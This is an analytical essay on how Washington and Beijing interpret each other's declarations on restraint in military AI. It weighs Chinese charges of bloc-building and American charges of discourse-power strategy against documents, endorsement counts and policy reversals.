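# How Washington and Beijing interpret each other's AI restraint statements

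## The statements and the people who interpret them

The United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, have both issued restraint statements, which are public declarations that a government will limit some development or use of AI, especially in war, or keep humans in charge of it. These statements are easy to make but hard to check, because foreigners rarely get to inspect the institutions that hold the research and the weapons. Officials and analysts in each country therefore try to work out why the other government made its statements, and they usually conclude that it acted out of self-interest.

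The two countries' unequal positions in AI add to the suspicion. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to UN figures that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A rule that freezes military AI at its current level favors whoever is ahead, while one that guarantees everyone access to the technology favors whoever is behind. This doesn't prove bad faith, but it means that almost any proposal can be explained as self-interest.

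### Three documents

Most of the quarrel concerns three texts. The earliest is a Chinese position paper on military AI. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted it on 13 December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. He called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under that treaty, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021).

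The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight headings. Under the first, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI. Further down, it asks them to keep weapon systems under human control, to try to ensure that people can suspend those systems at any time, and to treat humans as ultimately responsible for what the weapons do. It also calls for "self-restraint" in research and development. Under the last heading, which has less to do with weapons, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wants barriers to scientific exchange removed.

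The paper is non-binding, and it phrases almost every demand as something "countries need to" do. In it, China promises nothing specific about its own forces and deliberately leaves room for "developing advanced weapon systems" in legitimate defence.

The American text came fourteen months later, in February 2023, when the State Department unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Much of it was already Pentagon policy. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, the drafters were presenting to an international audience the principles that the Defense Department had adopted in 2020 and NATO's very similar ones. The first version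 listed twelve sets of best practices, which became ten measures in the version that states endorsed in November 2023.

The measures in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), as archived by AGORA, are mostly about management. Under them, states should have senior officials oversee systems with high-consequence uses, take steps such as legal reviews, reduce unintended bias, and train the people who operate the systems or approve their use. States should also test systems throughout their working lives and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The endorsing states also list things they "will" do, including carrying out the measures and releasing "appropriate information" about how they have done so.

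That "will" is firmer than anything in the Chinese paper, but it creates no legal duty, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in a clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the text, so his reading carries some weight. According to the commentary, the drafters meant the measure on making systems auditable to apply to a state's own defence personnel, not outsiders, which matters for anyone in Beijing wondering how to check compliance. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted their first plenary meeting, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China has not endorsed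 the declaration.

Xi Jinping announced the third text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, which centred on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is mainly about civilian AI. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has only one sentence on military AI, which calls on all countries to be prudent and responsible. Under the initiative, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, every country should have an equal right to develop AI, and states should discuss an international governing institution within the UN. China also opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The whole list follows the words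 "we would like to suggest", which is clearly non-binding language.

The phrase about exclusive groups is part of a longer-running Chinese complaint. The Chinese term "small circle" (小圈子) means an exclusive group of states, usually led by the United States, that makes rules without China. Three months before Xi's speech, China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was trying to build "exclusive small clubs". Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, interprets the remark as a reference to American export controls on semiconductors. If that is right, Chinese diplomats apply the idea to trade restrictions as well as to diplomatic groupings.

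The presidents have also reached understandings of their own, including the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons and the exchanges between Donald Trump and Xi in 2026. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recounts the 2024 agreement. Outsiders know such meetings largely through readouts, the accounts that governments publish of their own meetings. Each side issued its own readout after the November 2024 meeting.

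### Who speaks for China

The same statement carries different weight in Beijing depending on whether it comes from a tabloid columnist or a foreign ministry spokesman. The American scholars Alice Miller and Michael Swaine grade official Chinese comment by the office that issues it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes Miller as saying that authority depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". Leaders' speeches and formal ministry statements carry the most weight. Editorials in the *People's Daily* also rank high because the paper represents the Communist Party's Central Committee.

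Articles that Swaine calls "quasi-authoritative" rank below these. Their bylines are puns. The best known, Zhong Sheng (钟声), sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", and Swaine thinks the international staff of the *People's Daily* write the pieces. According to 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*, Miller does not count anything in the *Global Times*, the combative tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, as authoritative. The scale has limits because Chinese media, as Miller herself observed in an essay for the Hoover Institution, have dropped the uniformity that the older methods of reading them relied on.

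On this scale, Xi's Initiative ranks above the 2021 position paper, which came from diplomats, and both rank well above press comment on them. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an opinion column in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, presented the position paper as part of China's effort to "actively lead" international security governance. An American reader looking for proof of ambition will find it in that column, but the column carries much less authority than the position paper itself.

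Such columns are meant to build discourse power (话语权), a Chinese political term for the ability to set the terms, norms and agenda that others use. Krivokhizh and Soboleva (2025) describe a belief among Chinese leaders and scholars that having ideas is not enough while the West dominates the channels that carry them. In one small example, Zhang Jun sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October 2023, five days after Xi announced it, and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Delegates drafting UN texts on AI then had China's wording in their own files. American analysts have since adopted the term "discourse power", usually as an accusation.

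The armed forces have separate outlets. The defence ministry speaks for them in public. A USC Libraries guide to Chinese sources describes the *PLA Daily* as the authoritative newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. Officers and military academics also write under their own names, often about intelligentization (智能化), the Chinese military's term for rebuilding its forces around AI. Their articles are good evidence of what the army is studying but weak evidence of what the government has decided. The foreign ministry published both Chinese texts but does not command the forces that would have to honour them, which complicates any assessment of Chinese pledges.

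University institutes occupy a middle ground. The most important on this subject is the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, because its scholars meet Americans in a Track II dialogue, which is a series of regular talks between non-official experts of two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Zhu (2021), a CISS researcher, writes in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarised AI and options for a joint US-China response") that CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held five rounds on AI and security between June 2019 and the end of 2021. Senior military and diplomatic practitioners took part, and Zhu reports that they worried about a war that neither side intended.

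Zhu's report is dated 14 December 2021, the day after Li Song submitted the position paper in Geneva, and already lists that paper, along with the Pentagon's ethical principles, among the documents the two governments should explain to each other. This shows how quickly a new official text can enter the unofficial talks. Zhu also treats American promises about nuclear weapons as "signals of military restraint" and compares them with what the US Air Force was doing to its bombers at the time. He does not speak for the Chinese government, but American participants probably hear this kind of argument from their Chinese counterparts.

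### Who speaks for the United States

In the American case, legal force is a better guide than rank. An act of Congress binds the president, a presidential memorandum binds the departments, and a department's directive binds its own staff. The Political Declaration is not legally binding, and neither are the remarks of the diplomats who promoted it. Think-tank authors speak only for themselves, even if they used to hold office.

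The Pentagon rule that comes up most often is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. When announcing the update, the Department of Defense said that designers must build such weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. This standard differs from the "human control" in the Chinese texts and may be looser. The directive also requires reviews by senior officials before development and again before fielding, which Steene and Jenks cite as an example of what the Declaration recommends.

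Congress may now make the judgment rule harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the same words into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The statute would illustrate a credible pledge, meaning one that its audience has reason to expect will be kept because it is hard to break, can be verified or is matched by conduct. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but it would have to persuade Congress to change a statute, and Chinese analysts could see that obstacle from outside.

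They have good reason to care about the difference, because American policy on military AI has reversed since 2023. A Defense Department news story, Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, described the US government under Biden as "leading global efforts" on norms for military AI. The endorsers' plenary in March 2024 planned three working groups. The process stopped after Trump took office in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution risked leading to centralised global control over the technology and American forces. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

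In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) summed up the change as a move from governance first to speed first. But Trump also required that the systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he accused unnamed competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A Chinese analyst could accurately quote the memorandum as evidence either that Washington has dropped restraint or that it still claims the moral high ground.

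This record is hard to explain by a single American motive. In 2023 Chinese analysts were interpreting a government that was recruiting dozens of states to a set of norms, but by the end of 2025 that government was voting against such norms. Chinese policy has also changed, though less sharply. China was among the 57 governments that agreed to the call to action at the first REAIM summit in 2023. It did not support the 2024 text from Seoul, mainly, according to Just Security, because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, both countries declined to sign the joint declaration, as Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

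Interpreters of this record take three positions. Many Chinese commentators hold that American declarations serve to build alliances, improve the country's image or protect its lead. Many American analysts hold that Chinese initiatives are attempts to set the terms of debate. The third position is that both governments partly mean what they say, whatever else they want. One way to test all three is to examine the language of the statements, since "control" and "security" do not translate exactly. Another is to ask whether the interpreters are making known errors of judgment, such as assuming that a rival government works like their own. A third is to compare the leaders' own statements, and a fourth is to look at what each state goes on to build and how it votes.

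## The Chinese view: American declarations build blocs and protect a lead

Chinese critics make three charges against American statements on military AI, and often combine them. The first is that the United States and its friends write the rules for "responsible AI" in small circles that exclude China. The second is that the rules make the American armed forces look responsible, which wins Washington discourse power. The third is that the rules cover how armies behave but not their weapons, so the country with the best weapons keeps its advantage. Each charge could be true without the others. For example, a small group could exclude China and still write a good rule, and a government could improve its reputation with a rule that really does bind it.

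### The Tsinghua report on the Hague summit

All three charges appear in a short report by Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new directions in the global security governance of AI"). CISS, the Tsinghua centre, published it on 23 March 2023, five weeks after the first REAIM summit. Zhu also wrote the 2021 account of the Track II dialogue. Su was an undergraduate at a school of architectural engineering, so the byline is not a senior one, but Xiao Qian of CISS reviewed the text and Da Wei, the centre's director, approved it for release.

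The report starts with a dispute at a July 2022 meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ten states, including Argentina, refused to discuss the benefits of autonomous weapons and proposed a road map towards banning them. The United States and its allies instead proposed "principles and good practices", under which a weapon is acceptable if it complies with the relevant rules from design to use. According to Zhu and Su, the allies reasoned that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not exist yet, that people still controlled the existing ones, and that better technology would reduce any remaining risk. Zhu and Su argue that while the dispute dragged on, developed countries used "soft rules" to build their own advantage, and used their dominance of existing forums to form small circles against China.

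Zhu and Su draw their evidence for the small circles mostly from civilian bodies. They map the membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G20, and the Global Partnership on AI (initiated by France and Canada). The G7 countries, Australia and India belong to the core of all three. China and Russia appear only as participants in the G20's AI principles. Zhu and Su concede that a tight core makes agreement easier among its members, but they think it sidelines everyone else's proposals.

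Zhu and Su's best example of how American language on AI spreads is the OECD principles of May 2019. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, welcomed the principles as the first that the United States and like-minded democracies had committed to together. Zhu and Su find that the final text largely matched the tone of an American executive order on AI. China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which then adopted the OECD text.

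On the military side, they list NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense. They say the official purposes of this activity include preventing China from controlling technical standards. They conclude that Washington has turned AI governance into a security issue and is drawing its allies into a contest over who writes the rules.

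The Global Partnership fits Zhu and Su's argument less well. By their own account, the White House at first resisted the French and Canadian plan because it thought cautious rules would hold back the technology and duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, the French digital minister, tried to persuade Kratsios that the West needed common rules to avoid copying a Chinese model of using AI to control people. Zhu and Su say the Americans changed their minds because staying out would lose them their leadership of Western rule-making, while joining would let them misrepresent how China uses AI. They give no source for that motive. O's remark supports the idea that fear of China helped to form the group, but the Americans seem to have needed a good deal of persuading to join a group that Zhu and Su treat as theirs.

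### Rules for behaviour and rules for weapons

Zhu and Su base the charge about substance on what they heard in The Hague. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said there that arms control used to regulate capabilities or technologies, while recent talks aim to define responsible behaviour. She thought the newer approach was necessary. The American delegates took a similar approach, opposing irresponsible uses of force and presenting their own systems as compliant.

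Zhu and Su offer three possible reasons for the shift. First, nobody yet knows enough about military AI, or has defined its terms well enough, to specify which equipment to control. Second, technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before any agreement on controlling equipment. Third, a country that develops the language and technical apparatus of "responsible AI" early gains an advantage when others come to write norms. This explanation is more hedged than the usual charge that American declarations protect a lead. The first reason implies no self-interest, and a senior UN official with no American lead to protect supported the approach.

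The mechanism is still plausible. A ban on a class of weapons most constrains the country that has the most of them or expects to build the best ones. Requirements to test systems, train operators and carry out legal reviews burden every country, but they add less work for a military that already has the test ranges, lawyers and combat data. The Political Declaration largely restates existing Pentagon policy, so the United States could endorse it without having to do much more.

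Later negotiations in Geneva on autonomous weapons give the charge some support, because states with advanced forces broadly defended their freedom to build such weapons. In 2024 New Zealand, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross were among those who wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and allow them to target only objects, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits because they thought lawful use depends on context. The United States disputed that the laws of war rule out weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace.

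But China has advanced forces too. Zhu and Su themselves argue that only major powers can develop and field advanced military AI at scale, because they have the money, the researchers and the realistic training that produces good battlefield data. They list China among the few places that publish most of the world's AI research. If rules about behaviour favour rich and technically capable militaries, they favour China's over nearly everyone's except America's. Breaking Defense noted in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that the United States, its allies, Russia and China would all like some leeway to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Countries like Argentina therefore have the strongest complaint about the substance of the rules.

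### The "contrast" with China

Zhu and Su's discussion of reputation mostly reports what American officials told the summit. Diane Staheli, from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said the department had adopted six guidance documents on responsible AI. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said the January 2023 update of Directive 3000.09 was meant to establish norms and to show that the United States was a transparent world leader. Zhu and Su infer that Washington wants to be the model of responsible AI and so gain prestige when countries make international rules, though by their account Horowitz had more or less said so himself.

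The American press briefing before the launch was worse from Beijing's point of view. According to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), the announcement was intended to highlight a "contrast" between the American approach and that of its rivals, though the article doesn't attribute the quoted word to anyone. A senior defence official referred to "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China" and complained that neither country had said publicly what procedures it used to make sure its military AI worked safely and as intended.

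Zhu and Su quote the complaint about procedures and call it an attempt to stigmatise China along ideological lines. They argue that the United States will naturally write rules for military AI sooner than other countries, including its own allies, because it has more advanced technology, more experience of managing it and more use of it in combat. In their view, the official knew this and deliberately ignored it to accuse China of secrecy and hidden safety problems.

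This answer is partly convincing. An army has more reason to write rules on testing and supervision once it has systems to test and supervise, and the point about allies suggests that being slower doesn't necessarily mean having something to hide. If the answer is right, Chinese rules should appear as Chinese forces put more AI into service. But it fits the American record imperfectly. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, a decade before the Geneva meeting at which, in Zhu and Su's summary, the United States and its allies still maintained that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not exist.

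More importantly, the official was complaining about the absence of published rules. A lack of combat experience does not explain why a military would keep its rules secret. Zhu and Su never say whether the Chinese armed forces have comparable procedures, which would have answered the official directly.

Their choice of quotations is also a little odd, because they leave out "contrast" and "opaque", the two words that would have helped them most. They also leave out a State Department official in the same article who wanted "not just a NATO buy-in" but support from Asia and Latin America, and who worried that many governments would dismiss the declaration as great-power competition. That worry was reasonable. A government that hopes to recruit a rival doesn't usually tell reporters beforehand that the agreement will make the rival look bad, and the briefing remains the best single piece of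 evidence for the charge about reputation.

### The gap between promise and practice

Chinese academic journals put more weight on what the American military builds. Two articles in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies nearly accuse Washington of hypocrisy, although neither uses the word.

In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend towards AI in US military strategy and its effects"), Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) argue that the United States is adopting AI to win a strategic competition with other great powers, above all China. They discuss the Political Declaration under the heading of consolidating alliances and jointly developing intelligent systems, right after the AI Partnership for Defense, the AUKUS pact with Britain and Australia, and NATO's AI strategy. Next is a US–EU glossary of 65 AI terms, which they say is meant to unify the two sides' concepts. They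 present both the declaration and the glossary as efforts to set international standards with allies and take hold of discourse power.

Liu and Li's argument depends heavily on what they group the declaration with, but there is some evidence for it. They name ten countries that joined the AI Partnership for Defense, which they describe as meant to develop AI systems that work together. By November 2023, all of the ten except Israel had endorsed the Political Declaration. Liu and Li also find the link between ethics and influence in the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. By their summary, the Pentagon planned to develop AI faster, lead on military AI ethics and promote American values.

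Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) take on the most important American promise of all, that a human will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in US armaments on China–US strategic stability"), they accept that official American policy requires a "human in the loop". They argue that the promise will lose its meaning anyway, and the argument goes like this:

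- The American military is bringing AI into the surveillance, warning and command systems that support nuclear operations.
- AI also shortens the time for decisions. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon team, working with the US military, that cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.
- People under pressure trust machines too much. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, said they did little except approve its recommendations.
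- A commander in a nuclear crisis would therefore keep the final say and in practice defer to the machine's judgement.

This is a better argument than an accusation of lying, because it holds even if every American official is sincere. Some of the evidence for it is thin, though. Ding and Jiang cite an upgrade to an American nuclear command network as an example of AI spreading into nuclear systems, but the improvements they describe are to data storage and memory. They also say that an uncrewed nuclear strike by the new B-21 bomber cannot be ruled out, but this does not show that anyone plans one.

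Ding and Jiang are also less worried about the same technology in Chinese hands. They recommend using intelligent technology to strengthen China's forces, including by improving early warning and command systems, which they expect to lengthen decision time, reduce misjudgement and make crises more stable. Some of that may be true, but an American could make the same argument for American systems. They also want China to lead in international forums and increase its discourse power so that it can restrain Washington's pursuit of absolute military advantage. Their objection is therefore to who has discourse power, since they want China to seek it too.

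Xiao Qian, who reviewed the 2023 CISS report, gives a gentler account for an English-speaking audience. Replying to the American scholar Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) describes the two countries as caught in a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. She lists Washington's stated aim of "winning the AI race", its investment screening and export controls, and its exclusive technology alliances. To China, she writes, American technology restrictions look like an effort to contain its AI development and "preserve U.S. hegemony".

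Xiao reports this as a perception, without insisting that it is correct, and she grants that China's own industrial and overseas programmes made American policymakers wary. Her account also suggests why Chinese readers would distrust an American declaration whatever its intent, because they see it alongside everything else Washington is doing to Chinese technology.

### The American reply

American officials answer the charge about membership by pointing out that the declaration is open. "We invite all states to join us", Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in The Hague, as quoted in IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Almost a year later, Horowitz described the norms as things "all countries should be able to get behind", in Breaking Defense's *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy*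 (2024). States that endorse the declaration also commit to promoting its measures to the rest of the world.

Washington also changed the text to attract more support. The February 2023 version included a commitment to human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Some governments saw this as legitimising the weapons themselves, according to Palayer and Bruun, and the November version dropped it. The change is evidence of a real effort to reach beyond the usual partners, which weakens the charge about membership. But it also removed one of the few provisions on a specific weapon, so the charge about substance became stronger.

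The declaration's defenders can respond to the claim that it is mere image-making by pointing to the work it requires. Steene and Jenks explain in their commentary that a state endorsing it must give it political support and also ensure that its military and defence organisations adopt the measures. At the March 2024 meeting, endorsers set up working groups on assurance (testing and safeguards), accountability (training and documentation) and oversight (legal reviews and supervision by senior officials). Austria and Bahrain, neither of them a US treaty ally, were among the countries leading this work with the United States.

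The Pentagon's habit of publishing its rules is probably the best part of the American reply. Outsiders can check Staheli's six documents and Directive 3000.09, and Chinese scholars do. A Fudan University analysis of Trump's 2026 memorandum noted its order to update the directive and then review it every year, and concluded that this leaves Washington room to adjust its arrangements for human oversight. Publication let the Fudan analysts see that the rule might change, but didn't assure them that it would stay in place.

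The offer of membership also doesn't answer the more serious version of the small-circle complaint, which is about who wrote the principles. A country that endorses the declaration accepts its ten existing measures. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, provides for further discussions "among the endorsing States", who may refine the measures or add others they find appropriate. China could join and take part in those discussions, but it would be endorsing principles that came from the Pentagon and NATO, which a great power would dislike even if it agreed with all of them.

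Washington also kept military AI out of the UN General Assembly resolution on AI that it sponsored in March 2024. According to Breaking Defense, a senior official told reporters that this was "a purposeful choice" and that there were plenty of other places to discuss military uses. The choice was sensible, since the Americans wanted unanimous support and military AI was contentious. To a Chinese critic, it would still look like a familiar pattern in which Washington takes civilian AI to the forum where China has a vote and military AI to one where the Americans wrote the text.

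### Counting the endorsers

One way to test the bloc claim is to count the U.S. allies among the endorsing states. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023) names 45 governments besides the United States. In the count below, an ally is a country that belongs to NATO or has a separate defence treaty with Washington.

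| Group | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 29 | Every member except Norway, Poland and the United States itself |
| Other treaty allies | 3 | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Others | 13 | Armenia, Austria, Cyprus, Georgia, Ireland, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Malta, Morocco, San Marino, Singapore |

Allies make up 32 of the 45, or 71 percent. That count includes Sweden, which didn't join NATO until March 2024, so the figure on the day was 31, or 69 percent.

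The rates of endorsement show the pattern more clearly. Counting the Philippines and Thailand, 32 of the United States' 36 treaty allies endorsed (89 percent), compared with 12 of the 156 other UN members (about 8 percent). Kosovo, the thirteenth non-ally to endorse, is not a UN member. The allied count excludes the Latin American states tied to Washington by the Rio Treaty of 1947. Including them would lower the allied rate, since no Latin American country endorsed.

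Technical strength was even more concentrated among treaty allies. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* identified ten endorsers as leading countries in AI development, and all but Singapore were treaty allies.

The list then grew to 47 within weeks, according to Vergun, and to 58 by the end of 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun, who do not name the states. The allied share of the 58 still falls within a narrow range, from about 55 percent if every newcomer was a non-ally to about 62 percent if all four missing allies joined, assuming that nobody withdrew. The newcomers included Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and the Dominican Republic, which appears among the signatories in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), by Michael Depp.

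Chinese critics are right that the declaration's supporters were mostly American allies, but it is harder to say whether Washington designed it that way. Allies tend to sign first in any diplomatic campaign, especially when the text resembles principles they have already adopted through NATO. If a state had asked to endorse the declaration and been refused, that would be good evidence of deliberate exclusion, but none of these Chinese authors names such a state.

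Austria's membership is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the bloc exists to protect American weapons. Austria is militarily neutral, hosted a conference of 144 countries on autonomous weapons in April 2024, and sponsored a UN resolution on them later that year. In Geneva it argued, against the United States, that weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace would break the laws of war.

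Some American advice does sound like bloc-building. In the Lawfare version of his article, Depp admitted that there was "still a long way to go" in winning support, and proposed prioritizing countries where the United States hopes to base autonomous systems, such as the Philippines. Depp was not speaking for the government, but a Chinese analyst could cite his proposal almost as it stands to link the declaration to military positioning in Asia.

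The American reversal under Trump makes the Chinese case harder to assess. *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz now directs, finds that competition with China was behind both Biden's approach and Trump's. By the time of the A Coruña summit, the two powers seemed "increasingly detached" from the REAIM process, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, and Washington was no longer recruiting any group of states.

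Chinese critics gave much the same explanation when the United States declined to sign a declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an analyst named Jin, who argues that the United States stayed out at A Coruña to avoid real constraints while still presenting itself as a responsible user of AI. In 2023 Zhu and Su had attributed American activism on norms to the same wish to look responsible and stay ahead. If that motive explains promoting a declaration as well as it explains refusing to sign one, neither act is much evidence for it.

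The charge about substance is easier to test, and the reversal counts somewhat against the critics. If norms on responsible use placed no burden on the leading power, the Trump administration had little reason to object to them. Yet it voted against the UN's military AI resolution because it feared central control over American forces. The comparison is imperfect because the Political Declaration is a different and more American text, but at least some people in Washington evidently thought that norms of this kind could burden the United States.

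## The American view: Chinese initiatives are bids to set the terms of debate

American critics of China's AI diplomacy accuse Beijing of trying to take hold of discourse power, just as Liu and Li accuse Washington. These critics think China's initiatives mostly serve to spread its vocabulary and build institutions around it. They argue that if enough governments get used to discussing AI as a matter of sovereignty and development, China will get the rules it wants more easily, and foreigners will have more trouble raising subjects such as surveillance and censorship.

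The term "discourse power" came to Washington from the Communist Party. Xi told the Politburo in December 2013 that China had to work to raise its international discourse power. By 2020 Nadège Rolland, a China scholar at the National Bureau of Asian Research, was explaining the phrase to American readers as part of Beijing's plans for the international order. The English version is narrower than the Chinese, because the last character of 话语权 can mean "right" as well as "power". American analysts take the phrase as a claim to control the conversation, but it can also be a claim to be heard.

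An analyst who calls an initiative a discourse-power play is claiming that its purpose is to get other governments to start from Chinese terms and meet in forums that suit China. Usually the analyst also claims that the terms aren't neutral, so governments that adopt them end up favouring Chinese interests. Xi's instruction to the Politburo is decent evidence that China has this purpose in general, but not that it lies behind any particular text on AI. The claim about the terms' effect needs separate evidence. Neither claim implies that China will break the promises in its documents.

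### How Chinese rules might spread

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the fullest American case, though without using the term. Both are fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on relations with China.

Wong and Fedasiuk begin with China's domestic rules, writing that Chinese regulators have so far viewed the safety of AI models "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". Under measures from 2023, any generative model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values", and its developer must list it in a public registry. A stricter technical standard, TC260-003, requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent are "illegal and negative". Wong and Fedasiuk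 say that in practice this keeps out material the Party finds politically inconvenient.

Wong and Fedasiuk then describe how such rules could reach other countries. Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations in 2025. China has also agreed regional frameworks, including plans for an AI safety network with Southeast Asian governments. Wong and Fedasiuk consider infrastructure the most important channel. By their figures, Chinese companies have funded or won contracts for over $22 billion of telecom networks and other digital projects in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that already runs Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style regulation simply because it is convenient.

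American companies would then have to build a separate model for each such country, stay out of the market, or comply and take the blame for censorship. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it launched a self-censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. Chinese developers would have an easier time because their models already meet the rules.

This is a serious argument because it explains how influence over rules could turn into commercial advantage, and it holds even if everyone in Beijing is sincere. Wong and Fedasiuk think China would gain diplomatically even if its engagement had been mostly for show. But they don't name a country that has adopted anything like the training-data test. Their closest examples are joint AI standards announced with Laos and Cambodia, and an effort to translate Chinese technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. They also acknowledge a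 debate over whether China's many standards proposals reflect skill or just a wish to raise the count.

Their comparison with Europe weakens the case a little more. They say EU rules have led Apple and Meta to delay AI products there. If so, foreign regulation can burden American firms without being part of a bid for political control.

Most of the argument also has little to do with restraint. Wong and Fedasiuk could be right about the market for AI models, but neither that market nor a rule about what a chatbot may discuss shows whether China will keep weapons under human control.

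### The view from Congress and the State Department

American officials share much of this view but tend to talk about dependence and markets. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes a long-term contest "to shape the rapidly evolving global technological landscape".

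The commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* says that Chinese diplomats had travelled the world claiming that China was a more responsible steward of international order than the United States, but that this rhetoric was "far from the reality". That is close to an accusation of insincerity. However, the supporting examples are economic, such as subsidised exports and pressure through supply chains, and don't concern any pledge about AI.

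The commission has since turned to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its working paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI, which produces real-world data that may in turn help Chinese developers. A chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is subtitled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", meaning everything from the silicon to the finished model.

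In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and called the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. The chairmen compared it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was affordable and worked. The report also found that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance buyers want. This makes the claim of a deliberate strategy more plausible, but it also means that people have good reasons to use Chinese models that are unrelated to Chinese diplomacy.

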